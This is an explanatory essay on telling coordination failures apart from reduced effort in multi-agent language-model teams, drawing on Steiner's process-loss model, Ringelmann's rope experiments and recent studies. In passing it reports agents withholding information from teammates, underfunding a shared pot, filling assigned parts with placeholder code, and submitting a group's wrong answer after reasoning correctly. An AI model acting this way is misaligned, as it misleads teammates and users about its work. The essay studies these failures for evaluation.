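# Separating coordination failures from reduced effort in multi-agent AI evaluations

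## Why a team's score does not show what went wrong

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. In most current systems, each agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions and the messages and files it can see, reasons in text, calls tools such as a code interpreter, and posts results for the other agents to use. Developers build these teams to write software, search for new materials and debate hard questions, and evaluators score what the team produces. The score is often lower than one would expect from the members' individual abilities. Sometimes this is because the members' work does not fit together, and sometimes because some members do less than they would have done alone. Both problems can produce the same score, so the score alone may not show which one occurred.

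Suppose four coding agents each finish 10 subtasks in an hour when working alone. When all four work together on one project with a long list of subtasks, they finish a total of 22 in an hour.

Suppose all four agents worked exactly as they do alone and wrote 40 subtasks' worth of code between them. Two unknowingly wrote the same seven functions, so seven pieces were duplicates. Another agent saved old versions of files, overwriting six pieces that a teammate had just completed. Five more pieces failed their tests because they relied on functions that somebody had since renamed. Subtracting these 18 pieces leaves 22 completed subtasks.

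The team could also finish 22 subtasks without any agent interfering with another. Suppose two agents finished 10 each, a third finished two and then waited for instructions it did not need, and the fourth sent some encouraging messages but finished none.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) lists recent findings that agents that do well alone can do worse together, and that teams can hold back their strongest member. It adds that these studies score the team as a whole, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to any one model.

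### Steiner's accounting

The standard bookkeeping for such cases comes from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, whose theory of group productivity dates from 1966 and 1972. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, summarise it as follows. The demands of the task and the resources of the members together fix what a group could produce. What it does produce is usually less, and Steiner attributed the difference to faulty process:

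$$\text{actual performance} = \text{potential performance} - \text{process loss}$$

Potential performance is what the team would achieve if every member worked as it does alone and their work combined without loss. The four agents have a potential performance of 40 and a process loss of 18.

Adding up the solo scores is valid here because the subtasks accumulate, but other tasks combine contributions differently. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira, 2024) illustrates Steiner's classification with marching soldiers and orchestras, where the slowest or least proficient member can determine how the whole group performs. On other tasks, the strongest member matters most. For both kinds of task, four times ten would be the wrong figure for the team's potential.

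Process loss has two parts. *Coordination loss* arises when members mistime or duplicate their work, fail to pass it on, or produce incompatible pieces, with each member's effort held fixed. *Effort loss* arises when members put in less effort than they would alone. Psychologists call it motivation loss and reserve *social loafing* for effort loss that comes from members working in a group, or believing they are.

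A little notation makes the split exact. Let $P$ be potential performance, $A$ the team's actual score, and $W$ the amount of work that the members complete inside the team before any of it goes to waste. Then

$$\text{effort loss} = P - W, \qquad \text{coordination loss} = W - A,$$

and the two add up to $P - A$, whatever $W$ is. Both histories of the coding team fit, and so does any mixture of them:

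| What happened | Work completed ($W$) | Effort loss | Coordination loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works, much of the work clashes | 40 | 0 | 18 | 22 |
| Some members idle, nothing clashes | 22 | 18 | 0 | 22 |
| Some of each | 31 | 9 | 9 | 22 |

Some recent papers use "process loss" in a different sense from Steiner's. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) uses it for the share of runs in which a group of language models ends up below its best initial member. The coding team's 22 is higher than its best member's 10, so by that kind of rule it has no process loss, even though it has lost 45 percent of its potential in Steiner's sense.

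*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses Steiner's subtraction. Potential performance is the accuracy agents reach when each reconsiders its own answer without hearing from the others, and actual performance is their accuracy after debate. With 30 agents, the two differed by at most two percentage points on all three benchmarks, and the confidence intervals included zero. On a set of hard exam questions, for example, accuracy was 57.9 percent after debate and 58.7 percent after solitary reconsideration. Such a small difference leaves little loss to divide between poor coordination and reduced effort, but it doesn't quite prove that both losses were zero, because agents who gain from a good argument could make up for others who get confused by the debate.

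### One total, two unknowns

The evaluator of the coding team knows $P$ from the solo runs and $A$ from the team's score, but nobody has measured $W$. It could be anywhere from 22 to 40, or even higher if the members worked harder in the team than alone and then wasted even more of what they produced. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data determine the sum of two quantities but not the value of either one.

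Repeating the experiment would measure the 18 more precisely, but it would not show how much of it comes from coordination failures and how much from reduced effort. Varying the team's size doesn't help much either, because both losses can grow with size. A larger team has more links where coordination can fail, and each member has more teammates to leave the work to.

Even when agents visibly duplicate each other's work, the duplication may not explain a low team score. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) studied agents that choose trays of candidate materials to evaluate. In teams without a coordinator, only 5 to 10 percent of the trays were distinct. The five-agent team scored 0.756, against 0.876 for a search that picked trays at random on the same budget. The paper describes this gap as a coordination loss relative to random search, but warns that the data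 do not show that the overlap caused it. The random search also does not measure what these five agents could have done separately, so 0.876 is not their potential performance.

Economists face a similar problem in designing pay. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered workers who choose how hard to work and share what the team produces. The central restriction, as Border states it in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the model, is that an employer who can observe only the team's output can base pay only on that output. Suppose four workers split the output equally. If one of them adds 100 dollars by working another hour, she receives 25 dollars but does all the extra work, so she stops too early. Unequal splits don't solve the problem, because all four would have the right incentive only if each received the full value of the last dollar produced, and that dollar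 can be paid out only once. So, as Rasmusen (1987) restates the theorem, no contract that distributes exactly what the team makes can induce efficient effort.

The employer cannot fix this by docking the shirker's pay, because many different combinations of effort give the same total output. Holmstrom's solution is for someone outside the team to run a scheme that does not balance the budget, for example by withholding everyone's pay when output falls short. Such a scheme works without anyone finding out who held back.

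The theorem about pay applies only loosely to language models, since an agent is not penalized for reasoning unless its training or instructions penalize it. But the limit on what an outsider can infer applies fully. In one respect the evaluator is worse off than Holmstrom's employer. A shortfall proves that somebody held back only if output depends on effort alone, and a team of agents can also fall short because their work conflicts.

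### Ringelmann's rope

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, faced the same difficulty in the 1880s, when he measured how hard men could pull alone and in groups. For decades psychologists knew his result only from a short summary that the German psychologist Walther Moede published in 1927. Men in pairs each pulled, on average, 93 percent as hard as a man alone, men in threes 85 percent, and men in eights 49 percent. Eight men together therefore pulled about as hard as four men pulling separately.

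Kravitz and Martin (1986) found Ringelmann's original 1913 article and described it in *Ringelmann rediscovered*. Ringelmann was mainly interested in how different methods of pushing or pulling a load affected a worker's performance, and comparing individuals with groups was secondary. He attributed the drop in each worker's performance in groups to coordination loss, though he knew motivation might play a part. His measurements could not separate the two, because a man who pulls half a second late and a man who pulls half-heartedly both reduce the force measured on the rope.

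Steiner, too, attributed Ringelmann's result mainly to coordination failures. Research on social loafing nevertheless relied heavily on the same figures as evidence that people make less effort in groups. The argument could go on for so long because the figures are compatible with both explanations.

Ingham's group repeated the experiment with 102 male students in 17 groups of six. To remove mechanical sources of loss, they used footrests to keep the men from slipping and a crank to hold the rope taut, so that nobody had to spend strength lifting it. Men in pairs still pulled at only 91 percent of the solo average, men in threes at 82 percent and men in sixes at 78 percent. The decline was less steep than Ringelmann's and nearly stopped after the third man, probably in part because the better equipment had removed some of the coordination loss. But Ingham and colleagues acknowledged that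 these results did not show what caused the remaining loss. A further experiment, in which each man pulled alone while believing that others were pulling with him, showed that effort had fallen as well.

### What effort means for a language model

A language-model agent's effort is the task-relevant work that it can do and does: reasoning steps, tool calls, checks of its own or others' results, and replies to teammates who need something. An agent shows effort loss if it does less of this work in the team than it does alone on comparable tasks. This definition does not require the strain or willingness that "effort" suggests in people, nor does it require feelings or an intention to shirk.

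The coding teams in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) show why "task-relevant" and "could do" both matter. When agents had to divide the work among themselves, they went through many idle rounds, in which they communicated but completed no subtask. They would have looked busy by token count, because they were still using tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. But the idle rounds don't by themselves show low effort. Some agents were trying to work on a subtask that a teammate was already working on, and others were exchanging messages about what to do next. A blocked agent has less useful work available to it because of how the team is coordinated.

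### Competence shortfall and conformity

Before dividing the 18 between effort and coordination, the evaluator has to rule out two other explanations that can be mistaken for one of these losses.

*Competence shortfall* is failure at a step that an agent earnestly attempts but cannot do reliably. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) reports on teams built from ten language models of very different ability, with workload measured in tokens. Some teams used tokens but completed none of their project. Their scores alone would suggest that they had made no effort. If an agent also fails the step when working alone, the failure belongs in the estimate of potential performance, and there is no process loss to explain. Steps that exist only in a team, such as merging two people's code or summarising findings for a colleague, are harder to classify because an agent's solo record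 doesn't cover them. An agent may finish 10 subtasks alone and still be very bad at merging.

*Conformity* means giving the group's answer instead of one's own, regardless of how much effort one put in. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models problems along with a deliberately wrong consensus from simulated peers. They then compared each model's written reasoning with its final answer. In one condition with two simulated peers, the reasoning scored 0.68 for validity, but only 23% of the final answers were correct. The model seems to have worked out the right answer in many of the runs and then submitted a wrong one.

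Shehata and Li call the general phenomenon "cognitive loafing". The name is misleading for the gap between 0.68 and 0.23, because the agent had done the work and then discarded it. They distinguish this from a second failure, much closer to effort loss, in which the model disengages from the task and never carries out the derivation. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect on any of the three benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 fell from 1.00 to 0.43 on one of them when it faced two simulated peers.

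Steiner's framework misclassifies conformity as either effort loss or coordination loss, depending on how the evaluator measures $W$. Conformity looks like effort loss if the evaluator counts correct final answers, but like coordination loss if the evaluator counts correct private reasoning, because good work then seems to have been lost before it reached the team.

### Why the diagnosis matters

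The remedies for the two losses are different, and a remedy for the wrong one can fail completely.

Mieczkowski and her co-authors tried to prevent agents' work from clashing by assigning subtasks in advance. When the agents chose their own subtasks, they edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' earlier files, and started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. Assigning the subtasks in advance reduced the median number of failed tests from 19 to 4, and the median team went from slower than a single agent to 1.36 times as fast. Advance assignment also makes clear which agent is responsible for what, so in principle it could have raised effort too. But the researchers recorded the overwritten files and premature starts directly, and those problems disappeared under fixed assignment, so coordination is the likelier explanation.

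A better communication channel would do little for agents that hold back. *CollabSim* (2026) includes a trading game in which agents can invest for themselves, with a guaranteed doubling, or contribute to a group pot. In one failed run, the agents communicated well. They told one another that they preferred the private investment, which they considered "too reliable to risk on the group pot", and so they underfunded the pot. A better channel would only have let them agree sooner. This is a single run, and the agents held back money rather than work, so the parallel with effort is imperfect. Still, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found models that withheld information from teammates even though they had nothing to lose by sending it.

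Incentives and clearer responsibility are the natural remedies for withheld effort, but they would not help the coding team whose members already wrote 40 subtasks' worth of code. Pushing those agents to do more would probably produce more duplicates. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) paired an agent with simulated human colleagues. The team with two colleagues did more work and sent more messages than the teams with one, but it scored lowest, at 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the agent alone.

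Reducing one loss may increase the other. In the version of the coding team where two agents did nearly everything, coordination loss was zero, but only two agents were busy. If the evaluator gets the other two to work, the score may well rise by less than 18, because four busy agents have more opportunities to overwrite one another's files.

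## Choosing what to compare the team with

The coding team's potential performance was 40 because four agents each finished 10 subtasks alone. That figure assumes that solo scores can be added together, and that an agent that finishes 10 subtasks alone could also have finished 10 of those available to it in the team. If either assumption is wrong, the estimate of process loss is off by as much as the estimate of potential performance.

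Once an evaluator has measured $W$, each subtask by which she overestimates potential performance, $P$, adds one subtask to the apparent effort loss, $P - W$, without changing the coordination loss, $W - A$. Suppose a team of four agents completed 31 subtasks' worth of work. Its true potential was 34, because each agent had picked the easiest subtasks when working solo and there were not enough easy ones for all four. The true effort loss is 3, but an evaluator who assumes a potential of 40 will report 9.

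### The task sets the formula

Steiner classified tasks by how members' contributions combine. On an *additive* task the contributions accumulate. On a *disjunctive* task one member's solution is enough for the whole team. On a *conjunctive* task the team succeeds only if every member does. If $s_i$ is the score of member $i$ working alone, then

$$P_{\text{additive}} = \sum_i s_i, \qquad P_{\text{disjunctive}} = \max_i s_i, \qquad P_{\text{conjunctive}} = \min_i s_i.$$

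A conjunctive team can beat its weakest member's solo score if it can divide the work and give that member the easiest part.

These formulas describe a single attempt, and applying them to averages can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose four agents each succeed 70 percent of the time, and their failures are independent. On a task that any one of them can solve for the team, at least one succeeds in $1 - 0.3^4$, or 99 percent, of attempts. If the task has four parts that must all work, and each agent does one, the team succeeds in $0.7^4$, or 24 percent. An evaluator who used the lowest average score as the potential for the four-part task would expect 70 percent and infer a 46-point loss, even though every agent had worked exactly as it does alone. If the agents always failed on the same attempts, the team would succeed 70 percent of the time on both tasks. The evaluator therefore needs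 to know how often the agents succeed together as well as how often each succeeds.

One project can also contain all three types of task. Writing functions is additive, finding the cause of a bug is disjunctive, and the final build is conjunctive if one broken file stops it from running.

### Steps that have to wait

Adding up solo scores also assumes that everyone can work at once. Mieczkowski and colleagues take the correction from Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. If a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel and the rest must happen in sequence, $s$ agents can finish at most

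$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast as one. If a tenth of the coding project is sequential, four agents can be at most $1/(0.1 + 0.9/4) = 3.08$ times as fast as one. Their potential is then about 31 subtasks an hour instead of 40, and their process loss is 9 instead of 18. An evaluator who ignored the sequential tenth would probably blame the other 9 on low effort, because an agent waiting for a function that a teammate hasn't written yet completes no work.

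Mieczkowski and her co-authors compared this bound with the speed of teams of up to five agents working on preassigned subtasks. As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most on highly parallel projects and almost nothing on highly serial ones. Even on the most parallel projects, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the bound, though teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short. The law assumes that the parallel work divides evenly and that coordinating it takes no time, so the shortfall doesn't prove low effort.

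### Five baselines

Evaluators have used several baselines for the team's potential. These baselines measure different things, and only some estimate potential performance in Steiner's sense.

| Baseline | What it holds fixed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the team's whole budget | Total compute | Counts the cost of splitting the budget as a loss; hides losses if a lone agent cannot use the extra compute |
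| Nominal team: agents work separately and an evaluator pools their output | Number of agents and their solo effort | Hides losses if discussion gives the real team extra attempts at the problem |
| Best member | The strongest agent's solo work | Hides both losses on additive tasks |
| Scripted optimal policy | The rules of the task and the available information | Counts competence shortfall as effort or coordination loss |
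| The same agents revising without seeing peers | Number of agents and number of revisions | Hides effort loss if the agents still believe they have teammates |

A scripted policy is a program that performs the task as well as possible, so it can serve as a comparison only where a designer can find the best strategy. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* uses perfect play as its ceiling, in an environment simple enough for the best strategy to be obvious. In a harder environment, agents might fall far below the script only because they cannot do some of the steps.

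For the coding team, the natural baseline is a nominal team, corrected for sequential steps. Each agent works alone on its own share of the project, with the same tools and budget as in the team, and the evaluator merges the results. If agents need information from one another to do their shares, the nominal team scores badly because they can't exchange it, and its score is too low an estimate of the coding team's potential.

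### One agent with the whole budget

Somebody deciding whether to build a team will want to know what a single agent could do with the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. They tested a lone agent against four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and had their outputs joined by a program, agents that debated, agents that had the task divided among them by an orchestrator, and a hybrid that combined an orchestrator with messages between peers. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, as was the maximum total number of iterations, so a lone agent got more rounds than any one member of a team.

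Whether teams outperformed lone agents depended on the task. On a financial analysis benchmark, orchestrated teams averaged 63.1 percent and lone agents 34.9 percent. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, lone agents averaged 56.8 percent and every kind of team did worse. Hybrid teams averaged 34.6 percent, and teams whose agents worked separately averaged only 17.0 percent.

In the comparison that produced the last drop, of almost 40 points, each separate agent had fewer iterations than the lone agent, and the program that combined their outputs put them one after another without comparing them or taking a vote. The separate agents never exchanged a message, so the drop shouldn't be read as a failure of communication. It shouldn't be read as effort loss either, because an agent can't do work that its budget doesn't allow. To measure effort loss, the evaluator should give each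 agent the same budget in the solo run as it has in the team.

A team can also do worse than a lone agent because its orchestrator assigns unnecessary work, as happened on PlanCraft. To craft a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the item in three turns. An orchestrator divided the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, although looking it up was instantaneous, and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The other two may have worked as hard as they could, and a better communication channel between the agents would not have made their work useful.

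"The same compute" is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues capped iterations rather than tokens, and the communication overhead they measured relative to a single agent ranged from 58 percent for separate agents to 515 percent for the hybrid. Fixing the number of tokens would presumably have put the teams that communicate most at a greater disadvantage.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version of the preprint published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, concludes that the lone agent's score is the most robust predictor of whether a team will help. If that score is above a threshold, which the preprint puts at about 45 percent accuracy, extra agents are unlikely to improve the result. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94 percent of validation configurations on two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of command-line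 tasks. The paper describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems right, especially as those two benchmarks used only 20 problems per configuration.

The rule helps in deciding whether to use a team, but it is little help in finding where a team's losses come from. A team that ties with a strong lone agent might have no room to improve, or it might have wasted the work of three members.

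### The best member, and the best member for each question

The best member is a sensible baseline when a question has one right answer that any member might know. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four models in a team, let them discuss for four rounds, and took a majority vote of their final answers. They ran the experiment with and without telling the team who the expert was, which let them divide the team's shortfall against the expert into two parts. The *identification gap* is what the team loses by not knowing whom to follow, measured by how much it improves when told who the expert is. The *leveraging gap* is the shortfall that remains once the team has been told, because it still doesn't make full use of the expert.

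Pappu and colleagues took some of their tasks from research on human groups. In one, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire at sea, and only one member, the expert, receives the US Coast Guard's reasoning. The team's ranking error was 56 percent larger than the expert's. Naming the expert didn't help: the team's error was then 59 percent larger, and the change from 56 percent was well within the noise. A similar task about a crash on the Moon showed the same pattern. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise rather than finding it.

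They also tested five standard benchmarks, with 100 problems from each. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Team | Team, expert named | Best single member | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
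| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's headline figure is that teams lose up to 41.1 percent. That figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and compares the team's score of 28 percent with the 47.5 percent of questions that at least one member got right. The best single member scored 29 percent, only one point more than the team.

The larger figure treats whichever member got a question right as the expert on that question. No real team could be sure of matching it, because some of those right answers are lucky. If four agents guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 68 percent of the time ($1 - 0.75^4$), but the team would have no way to tell which guess to trust. The best single member's score is a more achievable standard, though it doesn't account for members knowing different things.

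The benchmark scores also don't fully support the claim that using expertise is the main problem. Naming the expert recovered 9 points on SimpleQA and left a gap of 2.3. It recovered 12 points and left 4 on MATH-500, and it recovered 7 and left 5.8 on GPQA Diamond. On these three benchmarks, the identification gap (the points recovered) was larger than the leveraging gap (the points left). The leveraging gap was larger on the other two, but with 100 problems each, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

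Neither gap measures effort. In the transcripts, teams did worse when non-experts proposed a compromise between the expert's view and their own, and when the expert gave way. A compromise leaves part of the expert's work unused, which is close to coordination loss. An expert who gives way may be conforming. The evaluator would still have to check whether the other members had thought about the problem as carefully as they would alone.

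For a small team, a more direct option is to run every possible sub-team. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* reports an experiment of this kind, with seven databases that help rank materials as the team members. Running all 128 combinations, including the empty one, removed the need to estimate how the team would do without a given member. Early in the search, the full set of seven reached a rank agreement of 0.737 with the measured order, while the best set of three reached 0.851. Databases can't reduce their effort, so the drop must come from how their rankings combine.

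The best of 128 combinations will look good partly by luck, so the researchers also chose the best set on half of the runs and tested it on the other half, where it still won. Removing members one at a time would have meant testing fewer combinations, but the results would have been misleading. In a version with eight databases, removing any one of them lowered the average result, even though the best set had only four. Similar databases could substitute for one another, so removing just one did not reveal the harm they did together.

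### The same agents without their peers

A team that discusses a problem gets to think about it more than once, unlike a nominal team made of first answers. For this reason, Bertalanič and Fortuna's baseline in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* had agents reconsider their answers alone.

Each agent first answers a question alone and then revises its answer twice. The revision prompt contains the agent's previous answer and a block of text supposedly from its peers. In the *debate* condition, the block holds the peers' real answers. In *self-correction*, it holds the agent's own previous answer, formatted as a peer's message. In the *noise* condition, it holds answers that agents gave to different questions. Self-correction keeps the revision but removes the peers' contribution. The noise condition tests whether irrelevant text that looks like discussion has an effect.

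The table below shows majority-vote accuracy for teams of 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The first-answer column was calculated by subtracting the gain reported for revision.

| Benchmark | First answers | Self-correction | Debate | Loss from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (exam questions) | 55.5 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 0.8 (−1.0 to 2.6) |
| GSM-Hard (maths word problems) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 1.9 (−0.2 to 3.9) |
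| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.8 | 31.3 | 31.8 | −0.5 (−4.5 to 3.5) |

On the maths problems, debate scores 16.4 points higher than a nominal team of first answers, but 1.9 points lower than the same agents revising without peers, and that smaller difference may be due to chance. An evaluator who made only the first comparison would attribute a large gain to teamwork, when nearly all of it came from the agents looking at the problem again.

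The self-correction baseline can miss reduced effort, though, because its prompt still asks the agent to "consider what other team members said". If mentioning teammates is enough to make a model work less, the model should work less in both conditions, and the subtraction will cancel the effect. The small differences in the table therefore show that the peers' actual messages did little net harm to accuracy, but don't rule out social loafing.

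### How many votes is a team of thirty?

Bertalanič and Fortuna also ask how much independent information a team's answers contain. They borrow a formula from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers, so that interviewing five of them tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers. If $N$ agents vote and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the average vote is $1 + (N-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent voters. The *effective team size* is the number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance:

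$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

For 30 agents debating GSM-Hard, $\rho$ was 0.542, so $N_{\text{eff}} = 30 / (1 + 29 \times 0.542) = 30 / 16.7$, or about 1.8. $N_{\text{eff}}$ was 6.1 under self-correction and 6.4 under noise. As $N$ grows with $\rho$ fixed, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so any number of agents correlated at 0.542 is equivalent to fewer than two independent voters.

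The difference between 1.8 and 6.1 looks large next to a difference in accuracy of less than two points. This is partly because these figures measure how varied the answers are, and a maths problem has endless possible wrong answers. If we compare only whether each agent's answer is right or wrong, the correlations between agents are 0.91 for debate and 0.69 for self-correction, which give effective sizes of 1.1 and 1.4.

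Correlation can change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna model it as $\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is zero, correlation stays constant and the effective size levels off at $1/c$. When $\beta$ is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. For debate, $\beta$ was at or near zero on all three benchmarks. When the formula was fitted to teams of two, three and five, its predictions for teams of seven to 30 were off by an average of 5.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32.2 percent for a simple power law. This is good evidence that the formula describes how redundancy grows in teams of identical agents with identical roles. The experiments did not cover agents with tools or separate jobs, like those in the coding team.

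Correlated answers can reduce 30 agents to 1.8 effective ones without any loss of effort or coordination, so this gap isn't necessarily process loss, even though both grow with team size. On MMLU-Hard, agreement between agents was already about 0.97 in the first round, before they had seen one another's answers. The agents agreed because they were copies of the same model answering the same question. Each had done its own work, and no message had gone missing.

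The estimate of potential performance should account for this kind of correlation. Thirty independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time reach a correct majority about 86 percent of the time, while thirty copies that always agree are right 60 percent of the time. An evaluator who assumed the copies were independent would find 26 percentage points of process loss in a team that had none. If she also measured $W$ by what the copies achieve working separately, she would attribute all 26 points to low effort.

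Discussion can make agents' answers more correlated, and this added correlation does come from interaction. On GSM-Hard, agreement between pairs of agents rose from 0.51 to 0.78 during debate. All 30 agents settled on the same wrong answer in 26 percent of problems, compared with 3 percent under self-correction, and no voting rule can correct a unanimous mistake. This looks like conformity, though agents also learned from one another. In teams of 10, changes from wrong to right answers outnumbered the reverse by about 18 to one.

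Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted curves of the same form to Ringelmann's rope-pulling data and to a later study of people shouting in groups. They call the resemblance a "structural analogy" and say they are not claiming that language models reproduce human psychology or social loafing. The quantities also differ, because a rope team that falls short has produced less force, while a debating team with a small $N_{\text{eff}}$ may have produced 30 complete answers that are all the same.

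The one change they found that reliably raised the ceiling was mixing models from three different families. On MMLU-Hard, this lowered $c$ from 0.85 to 0.54, which raised the ceiling from about 1.2 effective agents to 1.9. A mixed team needs its own baseline, because a vote among its members' separate answers may be more accurate than a vote among copies of one model. If mixing raises the team's score by less than it raises the team's potential, process loss has grown.

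## Measuring effort and coordination from the record of a run

To divide a team's process loss between effort and coordination, the evaluator still needs $W$, the total work completed, including any that is later wasted. The run's log is the natural place to look for it.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) proposes recording a run as a graph of timed events: creating a sub-agent, delegating a task, sending a message, using a tool, returning a result, combining other agents' results, and stopping. Such a log shows what each agent did and when, but not how those actions affected the outcome. Only one of the 84 works in the paper's collection explicitly estimates how the outcome would have changed without a particular message.

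From a log like this the evaluator can count several signs of effort for each agent. All of them can mislead, in either direction:

| What to count | The agent looks idle but isn't holding back | The agent looks busy but adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | A teammate's solution needs only a short check | The agent goes over the same two options again and again |
| Tool calls | One script does what used to take ten calls | The agent repeats a search that has already failed |
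| Tests run | The tests depend on a file that a teammate hasn't written | The agent reruns tests that already pass |
| Assigned parts attempted | A teammate has already done the part without reporting it | The agent fills each part with placeholder code |
| Requests answered | The request arrived after the agent's last turn | The agent promises to look into it and never does |
| Blank turns | The agent gets turns even when it has nothing to do | The agent avoids blank turns by paraphrasing its teammates |

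Some of these ambiguities are easy to remove. For example, an agent's response rate is easier to interpret when a script sends the requests at fixed times. Other ambiguities require someone to read the transcript.

High token counts can be a symptom of poor coordination. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden total. Agents running on Qwen3 often fell into endless reasoning when feedback about the group's total contradicted their own search, and these agents had the highest token counts in the study. One typical agent had received feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and kept rereading the instructions because no whole number lies between them. It did not account for its teammates' guesses changing too. Riedl made the experiments more reliable by telling agents to repeat their last guess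 if they were re-evaluating it more than once.

### Teams that work hard and finish nothing

*Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* gives the clearest example of token use failing to track completion. Each team had a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, who passed work from one to the next to build the video game Snake. The researchers ran each team about ten times and counted how many of six required functions worked. When all five members used one of the stronger models, the team completed some or all of the functions. Teams using weaker models completed none. Some of these teams used many tokens and wrote a lot of code, and even looked efficient in tokens per line, which the paper calls the "Sisyphus predicament". Others used few tokens and produced only a bare framework.

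A competence shortfall probably explains both groups of failing teams, since every member ran on a model too weak for the project. An evaluator who measured effort in tokens would instead conclude that the first group worked hard and the second made little effort.

The paper also claims that the busy failures occur just below the level of capability the project requires. The claim is partly circular, because the paper uses token counts to rank the teams that completed nothing. The results therefore don't show that teams get busier as they approach that level.

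One member's log can also change because a teammate is weak. When the researchers gave only the tester a weaker model, the engineer did much less debugging because the tester missed defects and the engineer had fewer reports to act on. The team spent less per line of code but completed less of the game. Anyone looking only at the engineer's log would see less effort, although the engineer's model and instructions had not changed.

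### Comparing an agent with its own solo curve

A token count is more informative if the evaluator knows how much work that many tokens usually produce. To measure this, she can run each agent alone on comparable subtasks with several fixed token budgets and plot quality against budget. She then adds a point for the number of tokens the agent used in the team and the quality it reached there.

Suppose each member of the coding team has this solo curve:

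| Tokens spent on subtasks in an hour | Subtasks finished |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 200,000 | 11 |

Working alone without a fixed budget, each of the four agents uses about 100,000 tokens and finishes 10 subtasks, so the team's potential is 40. If each agent also uses 100,000 tokens on its subtasks in the team, the curve predicts 40 finished subtasks. The team's score of 22 implies an effort loss of about zero and a coordination loss of about 18. If each agent uses only 50,000 tokens, the curve predicts 28, which implies an effort loss of 12 and a coordination loss of 6.

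In general, let $q_i(b)$ be what agent $i$ produces alone with budget $b$, let $b_i^0$ be the budget it uses when left to itself, and let $b_i$ be the budget it uses in the team. Then

$$P = \sum_i q_i(b_i^0), \qquad W \approx \sum_i q_i(b_i).$$

The first formula assumes an additive task without sequential steps. The second assumes that a token produces as much work in the team as it does when an agent works alone.

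If an agent uses its usual budget but produces worse work, reduced effort is probably not the cause. The agent may have received bad inputs, duplicated a teammate's work, deferred to the group, or failed at a step, such as merging, that it doesn't face when working alone. The curve doesn't show which of these happened, but more effort is unlikely to fix any of them.

The evaluator should set the budgets instead of sorting ordinary solo runs by length. Agents tend to reason longer about harder problems, so the longest runs may well have the lowest scores, and a curve drawn from ordinary runs could slope downward even if longer reasoning improves scores.

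She should also count tokens spent on necessary messages as effort. Suppose an agent uses 100,000 tokens in the team, including 50,000 to read and answer teammates' messages. If she enters only the other 50,000 on the curve, the agent will appear to have lost three subtasks through low effort. Since it worked as much as ever, she should record those subtasks as lost to coordination.

Finally, the curve is a poor way to estimate effort where it is nearly flat. An agent that drops from 200,000 tokens to 100,000 halves its token use but loses only one subtask. This may be a reasonable choice, and an evaluator who looked only at quality might not notice it.

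### Contribution is not effort

Evaluators can also measure how much the result depends on each agent. The simplest measure is *leave-one-out*, in which they remove an agent, run the team again, and see how far the score drops.

Suppose agent A finishes 10 subtasks alone and agent B finishes 6. Together they finish 12, because four of B's subtasks duplicate A's. Removing A lowers the score from 12 to 6, so A's leave-one-out contribution is 6. Removing B lowers it from 12 to 10, so B's is 2. These contributions add up to 8 rather than 12 because neither includes the four duplicated subtasks, which the team would still finish if either agent were removed.

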